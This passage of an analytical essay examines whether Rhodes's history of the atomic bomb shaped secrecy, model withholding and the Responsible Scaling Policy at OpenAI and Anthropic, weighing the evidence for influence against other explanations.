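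Aschenbrenner uses the story to argue that AI laboratories should protect their research methods as well as their finished models. A spy could copy a finished model, which is a file of numbers, but an employee can carry the methods in their head. He thinks stealing those methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He wants researchers to work in secure rooms, with background checks, constant monitoring and several people's approval before anyone can run code, and he wants data centres disconnected from outside networks. He accepts that this would slow research, but thinks America would be better off working at 90 per cent of its current speed than giving everything away.

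The history's influence on this argument is documented, because he cites the book and his reasoning relies on the episode. That doesn't show that the book changed his mind, since he may already have been worried about spies and found a good example in Rhodes. Nor does it show that any laboratory changed its practice, because he had left OpenAI by the time he published.

The same chapter also recommends *Inside the Aquarium*, a memoir by a defector from Soviet military intelligence, and thanks Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for suggesting it. This is a rare example of a named laboratory leader recommending a book that bears on security, although the book is about spying and Rhodes didn't write it.

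Barak read Rhodes and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, he argues that keeping the American project's existence secret did not prevent an arms race. Secrecy probably sped up the race after the war, because advocates of the hydrogen bomb could rely on inflated estimates of Soviet progress. American security officers followed Oppenheimer but missed extensive Soviet spying.

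Barak and Aschenbrenner disagree less than they appear to. Barak accepts that stolen technical details helped the Soviet Union. These included details about implosion and reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Aschenbrenner also cares most about details, since the basic idea of training large models on text is public. But the wartime project guarded its details far more closely than any AI company does, and Fuchs still leaked them, so Rhodes's history is better evidence that such secrets matter than that a laboratory can keep them.

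### Secrecy at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Amodei's efforts at OpenAI are a better test, because he could change how people worked there. In November 2017 he told national security officials in Washington that AI might eventually act too fast for people to supervise. The next year he began pressing OpenAI to review papers before publication for information hazards, which are risks that arise from knowledge becoming widely known. For example, a paper might alert China to an important advance.

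OpenAI's staff were used to publishing freely and sharing their code with one another. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* describes how Amodei wrote memos at his apartment on a computer with no network connection, then handed out printed copies. He once told a colleague he would not travel to China for fear of kidnapping. His safety team, which one former leader of OpenAI said "felt like a priesthood", kept many of its code repositories and chat channels closed to other employees, as the team that built GPT-3 later did.

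The physicist Gregory Breit had proposed something very similar in April 1940. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the project, he suggested that scientists form a censorship committee to control what journals published. As at OpenAI, the idea came from a researcher rather than the government.

Amodei also shared Szilard's view that caution meant assuming the technology would work. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with him, told Big Technology (2025) that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this is bound to worry about safety. In 2019, OpenAI's safety team worried that GPT-3, which nobody had trained yet, might match people at most tasks, and this delayed a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft by several months.

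The secrecy of Amodei's teams closely resembles what Szilard proposed, but it differs in whom it excluded. In recollections published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to keep discussing fission privately while publishing nothing. Amodei's teams closed off their work from people in the same organisation, which is more like how Groves ran the Manhattan Project, where most workers didn't know what they were making.

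Several other things could explain his secrecy. The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work was familiar to people worried about AI well before 2018. Amodei's earlier job at the Chinese company Baidu could have made him wary. Big Technology reports that a fight for control of the AI team there and interference by powerful people in China drove away much of the staff. Keeping code private would also have helped him in his struggle with OpenAI's leaders. His GPT-3 project had 50 to 60 per cent of the company's computing power, and some colleagues believed that his talk of safety was a way of taking over the company.

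Cory Weinberg connected these habits to Rhodes in The Information, writing that Amodei's fondness for the book was not surprising given how he had long behaved. Weinberg was using Amodei's behaviour to explain his liking for the book. That fits the possibility that Amodei liked Rhodes because he already thought this way at least as well as the possibility that he learned secrecy from reading about Szilard.

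The influence is plausible, and it would be the most important case if anyone could confirm it. But nobody has reported that Amodei mentioned Szilard or Rhodes in those years, or even that he had read the book by then.

### Secrecy at Anthropic

Big Technology reports that Anthropic's early plan was to publish what it learned, except for the core technical details of its models.

In *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus describes the resulting security precautions at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The building has no sign outside, and visitors may enter only two of the company's ten floors. A notice at the exit reminds employees to hide their badges, and the company gives out almost nothing with its name on it. When Lewis-Kraus visited, someone escorted him to the bathroom. He thought the precautions were probably justified, because people sometimes wait outside with long camera lenses.

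Ordinary business reasons explain Anthropic's office security well enough, though it resembles security at Los Alamos. Investors had valued the company at $350 billion when he wrote, largely because its researchers know things its competitors don't. Aschenbrenner himself holds up trading firms as a model of good security, since an hour's conversation could give away everything that makes them money. Those firms have reason to protect their secrets whether or not anyone there has read a history of the bomb.

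### A sense of mission

Amodei speaks to the whole company twice a month in meetings that employees call "Dario's Vision Quests". He puts a long document on the screen and talks about AI, politics, war and society, but little about the business. He told Emily Chang in *Inside Anthropic* that he talks for an hour, completely uncensored, and that having 3,000 people who share his view is one of the things that help him most in coping with pressure. This shared view also helped the company keep a consistent position during outside challenges such as the dispute with the Pentagon.

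A former employee said that staff regarded their work as a "once-in-a-civilization opportunity" because they believed that AI was improving exponentially, that this would not last forever, and that they had to act while it did. Someone at Los Alamos could have used the same phrase, but for a different reason.

Clark described something similar about the company's first year, when fewer than two dozen people met for lunch in a San Francisco park and brought their own chairs. He said the strangest thing was "how inevitable so much of it felt", and he too attributed this to the scaling laws. Amodei had been alarmed since GPT-2, a model from early 2019 that many colleagues found primitive. He later said he "freaked out" about what it was leading to and didn't know whether he was crazy or prescient.

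Recruitment explains much of the rest. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book about OpenAI, Karen Hao describes how effective altruists and others worried about AI used online forums to encourage one another to take jobs at the major laboratories and influence them from inside. Funding for AI safety research from donors connected to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that for seven years. The growing movement filled jobs at Anthropic and replaced the safety staff OpenAI had lost. These recruits brought their own vocabulary, including "p(doom)", and the belief that their careers might affect whether humanity survived.

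Opposition to a rival, Altman, also united the founders. Someone who spoke to them often in the early days said they thought he might bring about the end of the world, and called their opposition to him "an incredibly productive rallying cry".

So most of the sense of mission seems to have come before any reported reading. Rhodes's book may still have influenced how staff pictured themselves. A new employee who believes in the exponential curve knows that the work is urgent, but not what it is like to be a scientist at such a moment, and the book offers several examples. In 2023 Roose found staff comparing themselves to Oppenheimer, which suggests that some used the history in this way. But when Rhodes told the book club that every new technology sets off a panic, nobody reported that its members thought any less of their mission.

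### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026. The model found thousands of software security flaws, including some in every major operating system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could defend themselves before attackers had anything as good. Amodei told Chang that some of the first companies to try Mythos called it a "super weapon" and begged Anthropic not to release it.

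When Chang suggested to him that this was just good marketing, he pointed to the commercial cost, since Mythos had sped up research inside the company and would have done the same for paying customers. The claim is hard to check, because calling a model too dangerous to sell is also very good publicity. But holding back a product that people want does cost money, which makes the restraint harder to dismiss as marketing.

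Amodei said the company had a specific concern about cybersecurity and had chosen the organisations on that basis. His explanation was narrower than a comparison with the physicists who kept their results from Germany, which would also have suited the occasion. People who find flaws in software commonly tell its makers before the public, so that the makers have time to fix them. Project Glasswing applied the same idea to a tool that finds flaws.

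AI companies had also delayed models before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for a few months. In 2025 Anthropic's finance team complained about another precaution, the filters meant to stop Claude 4 models from helping with biological weapons. The filters were costly to run and often blocked harmless conversations, but Amodei said they were necessary.

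All this is good evidence that Anthropic keeps some of its safety practices even when they cost money, but none of it shows that histories of the bomb influenced those practices. The Mythos decision has close precedents in software and in the AI industry itself, so its resemblance to events in those histories is not evidence of influence.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the press reported that Rhodes's history was popular with the company's staff. The policy was the formal document most likely to show the book's influence.

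The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company called these levels AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

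Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, the American government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both systems require stricter precautions as the danger increases. Although the company was known for reading about the bomb, its staff looked to biology when they had to write rules. This was sensible, because biosafety offered a ready-made scale and the Manhattan Project, which built factories before finishing the research, had no comparable system to copy. But the choice counts heavily against the idea that the nuclear history shaped the policy.

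The policy's political strategy also differed from Bohr's approach. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to use evidence from its tests to persuade other companies and governments to act once models reached dangerous levels. Bohr thought agreement would be harder to reach once the bomb existed. By the company's account, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competition and growth.

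That explanation accompanied version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and loosened it considerably. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals on which the company will grade itself. It also requires reports on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, which outsiders will review in some cases. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause.

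Jared Kaplan told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave two more reasons in its own post. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but it could not show that the danger was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models had appeared before the trials finished. Second, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had said in a report that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

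The last two reasons are respectable, and the policy had done some good. It had pushed Anthropic to develop its filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the pledge to pause mattered most in the situation Kaplan described, when rivals are moving fast and stopping is expensive, and a pledge that doesn't hold in that situation does little to slow a race.

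Readers of Rhodes should recognise this reasoning from the race against a German bomb. Unlike Germany, Anthropic's competitors were real and close, but someone who took that history seriously might still have insisted on a condition under which the company would stop regardless of what they did. Nobody has reported that anyone at Anthropic used the bomb's history to argue for keeping or dropping the pledge.

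This makes the change weaker evidence for the justification theory than it first appears. Anthropic did relax a commitment when keeping it became burdensome, as the theory predicts. But the theory also requires the company to have used the history of the bomb to defend the commitment. Anthropic had used biosafety instead, and the policy only faintly resembles that history.

### When the comparison is useful

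People invoke the bomb when they want something from a government. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary, reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", meaning a crash programme to build AI as capable as people, and that he needed billions of dollars in public money to compete. According to the summary, an official looked into the claim and found no evidence that the project existed. The summary is a weak source, so the story may not be accurate.

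Amodei told Chang that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Export controls would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the comparison served the company's interests as well as his politics. But it also annoyed chipmakers that Anthropic depends on, and he said he had kept making the argument after signing deals with them, so he seems to believe it.

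Neither man needed to have read Rhodes to say these things, since everyone knows that the Manhattan Project was enormous and that nuclear weapons are dangerous. Their remarks are good evidence that the bomb is useful in an argument, but they do little to show that anyone learned anything from a history of it.

His record on another principle, unrelated to the bomb, fits the justification theory better. In 2018 he proposed that OpenAI's commercial arm should require any company or government seeking access to its most powerful AI to respect democracy and human rights. OpenAI's other leaders rejected the idea. Anthropic later took money from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Amodei told his staff that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. He gave up a principle he had held for years when it became expensive, and a lesson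 from a book would be under the same pressure.

### When did Amodei first read it?

Amodei's views on what scientists owe the world date back at least to university. As a student at Caltech, he wrote in the student newspaper on 3 March 2003 that most people there opposed the coming war in Iraq but "refuse to give one millisecond of their time" to stopping it, and he wanted this to change at once. He told Big Technology that his parents had given him a strong sense of responsibility. His father died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable within four years, and Amodei has said this is why he gets angry when people accuse him of wanting to slow science down.

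With this history, Amodei hardly needed Rhodes's book to make him feel responsible. When The Information's reporters looked for influences on him, few people close to Anthropic could name any beyond his sister, the other founders and his wife. The book may still have influenced him. It was published in 1986, when he was a small child, and a physics student with strong political opinions is the sort of person who might have read it. He may have done so before he wrote his letter about Iraq, long before his career in AI.

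The earliest dated sign that Dario Amodei had read Rhodes's book is his interview with Ezra Klein, which Ezra's Bookshelf's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024) lists under 12 April 2024. By then he had left OpenAI, started Anthropic and published its scaling policy. The book could have shaped all of those decisions if he read it at Caltech, but none of them if he first read it around the time of the interview.

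No interviewer appears to have asked him. His answer would help, but people often misremember what influenced them, and he is now publicly attached to Szilard. The memos he printed out for his colleagues at OpenAI would be better evidence because he wrote them during the arguments over secrecy. If one of them cites Szilard and the graphite, it would be the first documented evidence that the history influenced a laboratory's working practices.
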